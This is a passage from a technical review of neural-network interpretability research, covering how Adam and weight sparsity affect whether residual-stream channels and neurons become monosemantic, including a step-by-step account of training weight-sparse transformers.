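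Adam therefore benefits from some structure in the standard axes, but this structure need not involve residual channels. In a matrix that reads from the stream, the harmless rotation mixes exactly the weights that connect one neuron to different channels. This suggests that Adam can train well without treating those weights separately, which fits the good performance of the two rotated models described above. The NeurIPS version (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) adds that how close Adam's update is to an orthogonal matrix is a promising indicator of how well Adam will do in a given set of axes.

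Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, analyses mathematically which optimisers depend on the axes. He considers models that use two matrices only through their product, UVᵀ. Rotating the matrices to UQ and VQ leaves the product unchanged, since QQᵀ = I. An optimiser that uses only the current gradient G respects this symmetry if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. The rotation turns G into GQ but leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update rotates with the weights. SGD respects the symmetry, as do Muon and Shampoo, which Singh analyses separately because they also use past gradients. Adam, RMSProp and Lion do not respect it, so their updates depend on the axes.

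The query and key matrices of an attention head, which determine where the head attends, can be rotated together without changing the function the model computes. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as exactly the same function, but with these matrices rotated in one of them. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. This is direct evidence that an arbitrary choice of axes can change the model Adam produces. However, the experiment rotated axes inside attention heads, so it does not show how outlier channels arise in the residual stream.

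### Large channels are not necessarily meaningful

These experiments show that training can make residual channels differ from other directions. They provide little evidence about polysemanticity, because kurtosis compares the channels' activations at one token, while polysemanticity depends on how one channel behaves across many tokens.

A residual stream can have close to the maximum kurtosis whether its channels are monosemantic or polysemantic. For example, if exactly one of 1,280 channels is active at each token, the kurtosis is about 1,278, whether each channel stands for one concept or for ten unrelated concepts that occur at different tokens.

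Kurtosis can also be high when most channels are random mixtures of features. In the earlier example with one value of 20, the kurtosis of 74 comes entirely from one channel, and the other 1,279 could still be random mixtures. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, at least 95% of the channels in a typical layer never crossed the outlier threshold.

Kaul and colleagues observed that the same outlier channels are large whatever the input, and suspect that they are artifacts of the optimiser that don't represent any meaningful feature. A channel that always has the same large value gives later layers no information about whether a concept is present, although smaller variations around that value could.

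*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* tests more directly what individual residual channels represent. It covers 12 language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2, including three Mamba models, which are not transformers. For each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly people associate a word with a sense like taste, the researchers found the single channel that correlated with it best on one set of examples, then measured that channel's correlation on new examples. They repeated this after rotating the residual stream at random, and again after searching for the rotation that gave the best match.

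Single channels correlated slightly better with the targets than randomly rotated axes did, by an average of 0.018 for grammaticality and 0.054 for the sensory ratings. When the targets were the channels of another language model, the correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The best rotation outperformed the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin. So the dense models' channels are slightly more meaningful than random directions, but most of the structure the researchers looked for is not aligned with individual channels. This agrees with the earlier result for BERT, in which annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in single coordinates.

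A few channels with very large variations might explain part of the small advantage. A random rotation spreads each channel over all the axes, so these channels could dominate every rotated axis and make it less informative. The researchers reduced a related problem by leaving out the first token, whose activations are often orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens.

The same study also tracked how the difference between the original and rotated axes changes during training, by comparing pairs of models that differed only in random seed and training data order. Across five model sizes, the difference averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. This is further evidence that the difference comes mainly from training rather than from the architecture.

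To study how many channels each concept uses, the researchers trained simple linear readouts to predict each target from all the channels, then calculated the excess kurtosis of the readouts' weights. In every model, it was higher in the original axes than after random rotations, meaning that most of the weight was on fewer channels. A concept in a dense model may therefore be concentrated in somewhat fewer channels than a random direction would be. But the readouts do not measure how many other concepts use the same channels.

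The task also leaves the axes largely undetermined. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 125-million-parameter transformers that differed only in their random seed. He aligned two of them using the directions from which they predict the next token, then compared the directions that represented various concepts in their earlier layers. These were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.27 against 0.25 if only a small part of the alignment recurs across models.

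Oskin also chose a basis at random before training and added a penalty for correlations between the earlier layers' coordinates in that basis. The models adopted the basis and did as well on later tests. Researchers can therefore choose a transformer's axes in advance without an obvious loss of quality, at least at this size. But uncorrelated coordinates can still be polysemantic. In the earlier example of two features at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate mixes both features, yet the coordinates are uncorrelated if the features are independent and have equal variance.

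In a forum post from August 2026, Guda argues for a broader meaning of "privileged". She took the direction the model uses to score the token it is about to predict, removed it from the residual stream, and sorted the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts. Scrambling the most variable directions changed the model's output after about one token on average, compared with between five and six tokens for the next group and about 23 for random directions.

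Guda is right that being statistically unusual is a low bar, and that it matters what a direction does. But directions that vary more should have larger effects when scrambled, whether or not the predicted token is involved. Guda acknowledges that she has not tried starting from other tokens and that her random control is not entirely clean. More importantly for residual channels, her ordering would rotate with the model. A model and its rotated copy would have the same ordering but completely different channels, so the ordering cannot show that the channels are special.

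### MLP neurons and residual channels

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares MLP activations, whose basis the architecture privileges, with MLP outputs, whose basis it does not. An MLP layer's activations have one number per neuron, while its output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, has one number per residual channel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the study's main model, each layer has 14,336 neurons and the stream has 4,096 channels.

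The task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers scored each unit by its estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and fixed all other units of the same kind at their average values. They defined faithfulness as

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)],

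where m is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "nothing" means that all the units are at their averages. A value of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's preference.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs, even though each layer has more neurons than channels. This is probably because a dense neuron writes to nearly every channel, so its contribution is a single number as an activation but up to 4,096 numbers in the MLP output. The factor was also about 100 in Gemma 2 2B, and the pattern was similar in Gemma 2 9B.

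The raw residual stream, which adds up the outputs of many layers, also did worse than MLP activations. When the researchers selected units without using matching pairs of singular and plural sentences, circuits built from MLP activations were considerably smaller than those built from the alternatives, including the raw stream. RelP, a better method of estimating each unit's effect, improved the stream's results but also reduced the number of MLP neurons needed for near-perfect faithfulness to about 200.

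The study also tested sparse autoencoders with eight times as many features as the residual stream has channels. With the older estimation method, circuits made of these features were somewhat smaller than circuits made of MLP neurons, but this difference disappeared with RelP. Sparse autoencoders therefore looked better in earlier work partly because they were compared with MLP outputs, which share the residual stream's coordinates.

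The 100-fold difference in circuit size is good evidence that dense models spread a neuron's contribution over many residual channels, but it does not measure how many concepts each channel carries. A small circuit can still contain polysemantic units. One neuron in the agreement circuit takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. Arora and colleagues had to describe the two signs of each neuron separately, as if two concepts shared one axis in opposite directions.

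## Sparse-weight experiments in toy models and other architectures

Before Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers, researchers had tried sparse weights in small synthetic networks, image classifiers and one tiny transformer. Sparsity badly damaged some networks, made others easier to understand, and barely changed the units of others. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from differences in how researchers chose which weights to remove and in what they measured afterwards.

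### Networks with known features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tried to make neurons monosemantic without making the network worse at its task. Each input contained about eight active features out of a possible 512. A fixed random matrix P compressed the 512 feature values, f, into 64 numbers, x, and a network with one layer of neurons had to recover the original values:

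x = Pf, y = L₂ ReLU(L₁x + b).

Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could activate one at a time and see which neurons responded. They divided each neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. A neuron that responds equally to two features and to no others would score 0.5.

With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Monosemantic neurons tended to have negative biases, which suppress faint responses to other features. Starting all the biases near −1 therefore produced mostly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested.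 An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values, worked about as well at its best setting.

Even these networks kept 65 highly polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs. These neurons had positive biases and mainly passed on a linear function of the input.

Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons but needed more compute. Jermyn and colleagues hoped to reduce the compute with sparse weight matrices, whose connections they chose at random before training and never changed. Even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same compute.

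The task probably explains part of this failure. P spreads every feature over all 64 inputs, and training cannot change P. If a neuron connects to s of the inputs, the signal from its feature grows in proportion to s, while the interference from another active feature typically grows as √s. The signal-to-interference ratio is therefore about √s, which is 8 for a neuron with all 64 inputs and 4 for a neuron with 16. A transformer learns its own embedding and writing matrices, so it can concentrate a concept in a few channels, where a sparse neuron can read it without this loss.

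Choosing the connections at random also did damage. In later remarks on the paper, the researchers described preliminary results from a method that repeatedly removed the smallest weights and let others grow in their place, keeping the total number constant. This method did much better than fixed connections. A reader had asked whether the neurons were still monosemantic, but the researchers did not say.

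In 2025, Kong and colleagues also trained wide, sparse networks, on tasks with on-off inputs. At a fixed number of nonzero weights, adding neurons reduced interference between features and improved accuracy when many features had to share few neurons. Each feature in these tasks depends on only a few inputs, so a sparse neuron can receive all the inputs it needs, which may be why sparsity helped here and hurt in the earlier experiment. Their evidence for reduced polysemanticity is that each feature got more of the network's capacity and the features' directions overlapped less. This evidence does not depend on counting the features in each neuron, so it only indirectly addresses how many concepts each unit represents.

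### Features that share a unit by chance

Jermyn and colleagues tentatively saw polysemanticity as a way of coping with too few neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that it can also arise when there is room for every feature. Their toy model has n features and m hidden units, with m at least as large as n. It sees one feature at a time and has to reproduce it:

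h = Wᵀx, x′ = ReLU(Wh).

Row i of W, written Wᵢ, lists how strongly feature i activates each hidden unit. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, gives the loss as

Σᵢ [(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁].

The first term pushes each row towards length 1, so that the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The second penalises features for activating each other's outputs. The third is an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, equal to λ times the sum of their absolute values. Each input is a single feature with a value of 1, so the hidden activations are the entries of Wᵢ, and the third term is also an L1 penalty on the weights.

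The first term increases each entry of Wᵢ in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all nonzero entries at the same rate. Large entries therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature activates only one unit. Sparse weights should encourage this same alignment with the axes in the residual stream.

Which unit a feature ends up with depends mainly on which of its random starting weights was largest. Two features start with their largest weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training drives at least one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative, the ReLU removes the error, and both features stay. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and half the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic units is about

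n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m.

Lecomte and colleagues tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The measured number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 in the narrowest network and four in the widest. So with 256 units, about a quarter held two features and another quarter held none.

Adding units is an inefficient way to remove these collisions, because the expected number of collisions falls below one only when m exceeds n²/4, which is 16,384 units for 256 features. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests an untested alternative, which is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

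A reader objected that the result depends on training the network on only one feature at a time. If two features with opposite signs were active together, they would cancel out, so training would favor separating them. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The objection is strongest for common features, since two independent features that each occur on one input in 1,000 would occur together on only one input in a million.

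The workshop paper named noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also lists as a possible cause the redundancy that networks develop under training noise such as dropout. Another review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), treats the mechanism as established in stylised settings and observed in trained models. It concludes that polysemantic responses alone cannot show whether a network has run out of dimensions.

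### Pruned image classifiers

Weight pruning removes connections from a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked whether it also makes the remaining units easier to interpret. They repeatedly removed 20% of the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and retrained the network from its weights at an early point in training.

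They compared the image regions that activated each unit most strongly with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap between the two regions, divided by their combined area, was above 0.05.

Across three networks trained from different starting weights, the number of interpretable units among the 2,048 examined stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. With further pruning, both that number and accuracy gradually declined. Frankle and Bau conclude that pruning did not increase interpretability, although it removed most of the weights before reducing it.

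Their measure could also miss a change in polysemanticity. Suppose a unit picks out 100 pixels of cat faces and 100 pixels of cars in images that contain 1,000 pixels labelled "cat". The overlap is 100 pixels and the combined area is 1,100, so the score is 0.09, which is high enough for the unit to count as a cat detector. If pruning removed its response to cars, the score would rise to 0.1 and the number of interpretable units would not change.

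von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned GoogLeNet, also known as Inception v1, the network with the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. They removed single weights, whole filters or input channels. The last method worked best. With 60% of its parameters removed, the retrained network reached an accuracy of 72.3%, slightly above the 72.1% of an unpruned network that had received the same 50 extra rounds of training.

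They measured interpretability with an automated score based on whether the images that strongly activate a unit resemble each other, and likewise for the images that weakly activate it. The score's correlation with the fraction of weights pruned was 0.092, which they did not consider significant. They also doubted the score itself, because networks with an accuracy of only 0.1% could still score highly. Those high scores may be correct, since a unit that responds to one colour may be easy to understand but useless for classification. It was more surprising that the final units scored low, because each stands for one class of object and should be easy to interpret. The study found no improvement in interpretability, but its measure may not have been able to detect one.

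### Sparse final layers

Making only the last layer sparse did produce a clear benefit. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of a trained network and fitted a new final layer to them, with a penalty on the absolute values and squares of the weights. For ResNet-50, the sparse layer could use 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. The sparse layer they chose for closer study reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

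When each final layer could use only its ten most heavily weighted features per class, the sparse layer kept an accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 58.5% for the dense layer. Looking at a few features therefore gives a more complete picture of the sparse layer's decisions than of the dense layer's.

They also showed annotators five features that a final layer used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would match most strongly to that class. The annotators were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing.

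Sparsity improved interpretability here, but it cannot have made any feature less polysemantic, because both layers used the same features. It changed which features the annotators had to look at and how much of the decision those features explained.

### Brain-inspired modular training

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) made networks sparse during training instead of afterwards. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes every connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight. It also swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the connections. If position does not affect the penalty, it becomes an ordinary L1 penalty. The method makes most weights very small rather than exactly zero.

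The effect on performance varied by task. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other classification tasks. Error rose on three tasks that required the network to reproduce a formula, by about 30% on one and by factors of about 8 and 11 on the others, but it remained small.

Some of the resulting units had simple meanings. In a network that computed the distance between two points, the only active neuron in one layer closely tracked the squared distance, which was needed for the next step. Another network learned to combine permutations of four objects. Only nine coordinates of its embedding were active, and one of them encoded whether a permutation was even or odd.

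A third network added numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Like ordinary networks, it represented the numbers as rings. Researchers usually have to rotate a network's activations to find these rings, but here they were already aligned with the coordinate axes, probably because the L1 penalty also applied to the embedding. The embedding does not pass through a nonlinear function, so this is evidence that penalising weights can align a linear representation with its axes.

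Liu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with 32 residual channels, removing LayerNorm because it conflicted with sparsity. The model was given x₁ and y₁ = wx₁ and had to predict wx for a new x, which requires inferring w. Several residual channels correlated with w, but none determined it perfectly. Channels 8 and 9 together carried information about w in a nonlinear way, as did channels 11 and 19.

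This experiment is an early direct look at the residual stream of a model trained with sparse weights. One quantity still occupied several channels, so sparse training does not always reduce the number of channels per concept to one. However, the task has very few concepts, and the experiment did not compare the number of concepts per channel with that in a dense transformer.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether the method helps researchers find circuits. Nainani used attention-free networks that classified handwritten digits, and searched for the neurons that detect straight lines and those that detect circles, which distinguish an 8 from a 3. The table shows how much the circuit's output scores differ from the whole network's, so lower is better.

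| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 |

Most of the improvement came from the L1 penalty. For straight lines, the further gain from modular training was much smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.3. Nainani also warned that sparse training might compress a network until all its neurons were polysemantic, in which case finding a small circuit would not make it understandable. He did not test this, but suggested studying how modular training affects superposition. Liu and others have since applied the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, but again to study modularity.

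### A proposal for sparse recurrent language models

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, proposed building language models from recurrent networks in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1, most weights are 0, and every activation is either on or off. Such a model would be equivalent to a circuit of logic gates, so researchers could simplify it with standard tools for logic. The author hoped that it would separate into mostly independent modules.

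The post had no experimental results. One commenter objected that a network with such coarse weights would need many more neurons to match existing models, and would be no easier to interpret. Another thought it might need 10,000 times as many weights, but saw that as a possible strength if each weight did less. The author accepted that a state of n on-off units can represent more than n features, and planned to look for other remedies if superposition persisted. On-off units therefore don't guarantee monosemanticity. The proposal is better evidence of early interest in sparse language models than of how sparsity affects them.

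### From neurons to residual channels

These networks differ from a sparse transformer mainly because most of their units pass individually through a nonlinear function and because several of the studies removed weights only after training.

| Study | Network | Nonlinear function on each unit? | How the weights became sparse | Result for the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues | Toy network | Yes | Random connections, fixed before training | Much higher loss |
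| Lecomte and colleagues | Toy network | No | L1 penalty during training | Aligned with features, but some held two |
| Frankle and Bau | ResNet-50 | Yes | Pruning and retraining | About as many interpretable units |
| von Rad and Seuffert | GoogLeNet | Yes | Pruning and retraining | No significant change in score |
| Wong and colleagues | ResNet-50 and others | Yes | New final layer after training | Units unchanged, decisions easier to predict |
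| Liu and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | No, for residual channels | Distance-weighted penalty during training | One quantity spread over several channels |

Networks that apply a nonlinear function to each unit have privileged axes even before pruning, yet they still contain polysemantic neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a ResNet-50 neuron that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Pruning such a network can't show what happens when sparse weights themselves create the privileged axes, as they would in the residual stream. The lack of improvement in pruned image classifiers is therefore weak evidence about residual channels.

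The negative biases that Jermyn and colleagues used do not transfer directly to the residual stream either, because a residual channel has no ReLU of its own to remove weak responses. Biases on the neurons that take input from the stream would leave the channel itself polysemantic, as in the pair-coding example.

This difference affects the evidence on axis alignment less. The hidden units in Lecomte and colleagues' model and the embedding in the modular-addition network are both linear, and an L1 penalty aligned both with their axes. This supports the theoretical prediction that sparse weights align concepts with residual channels.

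Concepts could also share channels by chance in the residual stream. If a residual stream had 2,048 concepts and 2,048 channels, and the assumptions of Lecomte and colleagues held, about 512 channels would carry two concepts with opposite signs. Reducing the expected number of shared channels below one would require more than a million channels. A real model could have less sharing if its concepts occur together often enough for training to separate them, or more if it has more concepts than channels.

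None of the toy models has a channel that many layers write to. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, a single matrix both writes and reads the hidden units. In a transformer, a concept that first appears in the tenth layer may have to share a channel with one from the second layer, and no layer can rearrange the channels for its own use. Liu and colleagues ran into this constraint when they swapped neurons, because every layer connected to the residual stream had to use the same order. ResNet-50 also adds the outputs of successive blocks, but its standard design applies a ReLU after each addition, so it is not a close substitute.

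### From pruning to sparse training

Pruning starts with a dense network whose units already respond to particular concepts, and many of these units can keep responding to the same ones. After Frankle and Bau pruned 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept, even though the network had been retrained almost from the beginning. They suggested that other ways of retraining might give different results.

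Their networks were also much less sparse than the sparsest transformers of Gao and colleagues, in which only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. If the remaining weights were evenly spread, a unit with 2,048 possible inputs would keep about 344 of them with 16.8% of the weights remaining, but only about two with one in 1,000 remaining. The theoretical argument for monosemantic units is much weaker for a unit with hundreds of inputs.

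In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images. Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups. The circuits behind the model's decisions about each class also contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. The circuits contained as many nodes as the dense model's, and different classes shared those nodes just as much.

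Zhang included a dense model given the same kind of further training without pruning. Except on measures of the weights and circuits, this training changed the results about as much as pruning did, so without this control, its effects could be mistaken for effects of sparsity. The study is good evidence that removing weights from a trained transformer need not simplify what its units do. It does not show whether a transformer trained with sparse weights from early on would assign concepts differently.

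The sparse toy networks that failed in 2022 had random, fixed connections, so their failure does not show that weight-sparse transformers would fail too. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, these transformers start out dense and keep only their largest weights as the limit on nonzero weights (L0) tightens, so training influences which connections survive. But features can come to share a channel while the network is still dense. The L0 limit does little to separate two concepts that share a channel with opposite signs, because sharing requires no extra weights.

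## How a weight-sparse transformer is trained

Gao and colleagues (ICML 2026) train a sparse transformer much like a dense one. The main difference is that they set all but the largest weights to zero at the end of every training step. This limits the number of nonzero weights in each matrix, but not the number attached to any one residual channel, so it does not directly penalise sharing a channel.

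### The training loop

The model starts out dense. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of text through the model and calculate the gradient of the loss (the usual next-token prediction error) for every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. If the root-mean-square size of the gradient is above 1, scale it down to 1.
3. Update Adam's running averages, m and v, for every weight, and change each weight w by −η[m/(√v + ε) + λw]. This is AdamW, which is Adam with a separate term, λw, that shrinks the weights.
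4. Look up the fraction f of weights that may currently be nonzero.
5. In each matrix, keep the fraction f of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero, unless this would leave a neuron or attention channel with fewer than four. (An attention channel is one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values.)

The last step uses the same fraction for every matrix, including the embedding and the final matrix that scores the next token. The biases are sparse too.

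Suppose two neurons, A and B, read from four residual channels, and only three of the eight weights may be nonzero. We ignore the four-weight minimum to keep the example small. Let η = 0.1, which makes the changes easy to see, and let λ = ε = 0.1, as in the actual models.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the step | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| A, after AdamW | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
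| A, after the cut | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, before the step | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B, after AdamW | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| B, after the cut | 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0 |

B's weight from channel 3 was zero, but it still had a gradient. If m is −0.7 and √v is 0.9, AdamW raises the weight by 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.07. That makes it the third-largest weight in the matrix, so it is kept and A's connection to channel 4 is removed. B's weight from channel 1 reached only 0.05, so it goes back to zero.

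A connection can therefore return only if a single step makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. Earlier updates that fell short are erased from the weight, but their gradients still affect m, so a gradient that keeps pointing the same way can produce larger steps. This is one reason to keep m and v for the zeroed weights. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important entries of m and v, training got noticeably worse. Keeping all the entries makes m and v as large as in a dense model, which is part of why sparse training takes so many computing resources.

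The example also shows why the method has a minimum number of weights per neuron. A and B compete for the same three places, and a neuron that loses all its connections is dead. Gao and colleagues set the minimum at four to make this rarer, but many neurons still died. They later doubted the rule was worthwhile, because it increased the loss and had no clear effect on interpretability. The rule may also keep useless neurons alive, which could make a random sample of units look less monosemantic than the units the model relies on.

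### The schedules for sparsity and learning rate

The allowed fraction f falls linearly from 1 to its target during the first half of training, then stays there. The learning rate warms up over the first 1% of training and later decays, and this schedule is multiplied by 1/√L0. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, and that lowering L0 gradually did not help without this adjustment.

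The paper doesn't explain the square root, but a plausible reason is that the sum of a neuron's inputs typically grows as √s when it has s independent inputs of similar size. With a hundredth as many inputs, the remaining weights have to be about ten times larger to produce a total of the same size, and the steps that adjust them should grow in proportion.

The table shows the schedule for a target of one nonzero weight in 1,000. For comparison, it includes an exponential schedule, which reduces f by the same percentage at every step.

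| Training completed | f, straight line | Learning-rate multiplier, straight line | f, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 | 3.2% |
| 45% | 10% | 3.1 | 0.2% |
| 49% | 2.1% | 6.9 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 31.6 | 0.1% |

Under the linear schedule, more than half of the model's weights are nonzero for the first quarter of training, and most of the proportional reduction happens just before the halfway point. This gives unrelated concepts plenty of time to start sharing a channel while the model can still have many connections. Gao and colleagues found that spreading the reduction over 80% of training worked better for their largest and sparsest models.

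For *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) retrained models of this kind on short stories and used the exponential schedule because it gave a slightly lower loss. Gao and colleagues also tried schedules that made the model sparse within the first few steps, and some reached a similar final loss. Neither study reports a comparison of channels under slow and fast schedules, which would show whether the early dense period leaves lasting polysemanticity.

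Because of a bug, the embedding, final matrix and biases became sparse over relatively few steps in the middle of training, rather than on the intended schedule. Gao and colleagues kept the bug because fixing it seemed to make both the loss and the circuits very slightly worse.

The remaining settings mostly keep training stable. Gradient clipping (step 2) was essential. The warm-up allowed higher learning rates, and the researchers searched for the best learning rate in every experiment. Adam's averages use β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

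Adam's ε is set to 0.1, far larger than the usual value of about 10⁻⁸. For any weight whose gradients are usually much smaller than 0.1, √v has little effect and the step is roughly proportional to m, as in SGD with momentum. Adam's separate rescaling of each weight is a main cause of outlier channels in dense models, so the large ε could change how the residual stream uses its axes, apart from any effect of sparsity. Comparison with a dense model trained with an ordinary ε would therefore not isolate the effect of sparse weights.

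### Size and sparsity of the models

Most of the models have 8 layers, 2,048 residual channels and a context of 256 tokens, and use a GPT-2 design. The sparsest have about one nonzero weight in 1,000, but others are less sparse. In the main comparison of model sizes, the number of nonzero weights (L0) ranged from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. The model that *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* later examined has about one nonzero weight in 100.

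The residual stream starts with the embedding, a table of 2,048 tokens by 2,048 channels. If one entry in 100 is nonzero, each token writes to about 20 channels and each channel receives about 20 tokens. At one in 1,000, both numbers fall to about two. A channel that receives 20 tokens can still be monosemantic if the tokens are related, as the various tokens that open a bracket are, but L0 counts only the nonzero weights and doesn't measure whether the tokens are related.

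Having two tokens per channel doesn't guarantee monosemanticity either. A model can distinguish all 2,048 tokens by giving each a unique pair of channels, even if every channel carries two unrelated tokens. This is the pair-coding scheme from the theory above.

At least one model differs from these settings. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, lists the 118-million-parameter model that the circuit for closing strings came from. OpenAI trained it with a somewhat older method that used several values of L0 at once. The circuit includes attention in layer 10, so the model must have more than the usual 8 layers.

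Drori's models differ more, as they have only two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. The three sparse models have 1,024, 3,072 and 4,096 channels, and one in 64, 200 and 500 of their weights is nonzero, respectively. Drori found that the training method also worked on ordinary English, at least at this small scale.

### Choices that affect the residual stream

RMSNorm keeps an empty channel at zero for the layers that read it. For example, it rescales (4, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm would first subtract the mean, giving (3, −1, −1, −1) before rescaling, so the three channels that nothing had written to would appear active.

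AbsTopK, the rule that limits activations, usually keeps the quarter with the largest magnitudes. It acts on each layer's reads and writes, and on the neurons, queries, keys and values in between.

The residual stream can still be dense. In a stream with 2,048 channels, each attention or MLP layer can write to at most 512 channels for a given token, but different layers can write to different channels, so four layers could fill the stream. Gao and colleagues report that the stream's values are rarely exactly zero. Drori instead applied the one-in-four limit to the stream itself, which slightly lowered the loss. "Activation sparsity" therefore means something different in the two sets of models.

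Limiting how many channel values a layer reads can reduce the problems caused by a shared channel without making that channel monosemantic. If a channel carries one concept strongly and another weakly, the weak value will often fall outside the largest quarter and not reach the next layer, but the channel still responds to both concepts. AbsTopK also ignores signs, so it does not separate two concepts that push the same channel in opposite directions.

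One part of the model, a bigram table, is deliberately dense. It contains a number for every pair of tokens, and the model adds the row for the latest token directly to the scores for the next one. For example, after `import`, the table could raise the score of every token that commonly follows it. The table bypasses the residual stream, so the sparse weights do not have to store simple word-pair statistics. It has 2,048 × 2,048 entries (about 4.2 million), which is more than the entire L0 of the smaller models in the main comparison. Removing the table increased the loss.

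The table could itself reduce polysemanticity, because it holds information that the channels would otherwise carry. A dense model without such a table would have to fit more information into its residual stream, whatever the effect of sparse weights.

Positional information can also take up space in the residual stream. Most of the models have no positional embeddings, and leaving them out made little difference to the loss. Some earlier models stored positions in extra channels that layers could read but not write to, so layers could not add other concepts to those channels. Gao and colleagues found that this arrangement made activity within the attention heads sparser.

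The attention heads are small, with 16 channels each. Gao and colleagues had the impression that this made heads more monosemantic, although it used the hardware less efficiently. Some models also have an attention sink in each head, a learned number that lets the head's attention weights add up to less than 1, as in the modified softmax of Kaul and colleagues. Sinks made the attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss.

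### Training data

The models learned from Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. The dataset consists of 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of code closer to the full range of Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simple code.

Gao and colleagues took the idea from *TinyStories*, an earlier project that trained small language models on simple children's stories. They hoped that simpler data would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but they did not test how much it contributed. Simple code probably contains fewer concepts than ordinary text, so more of them can have their own channel in a stream of 2,048 channels.

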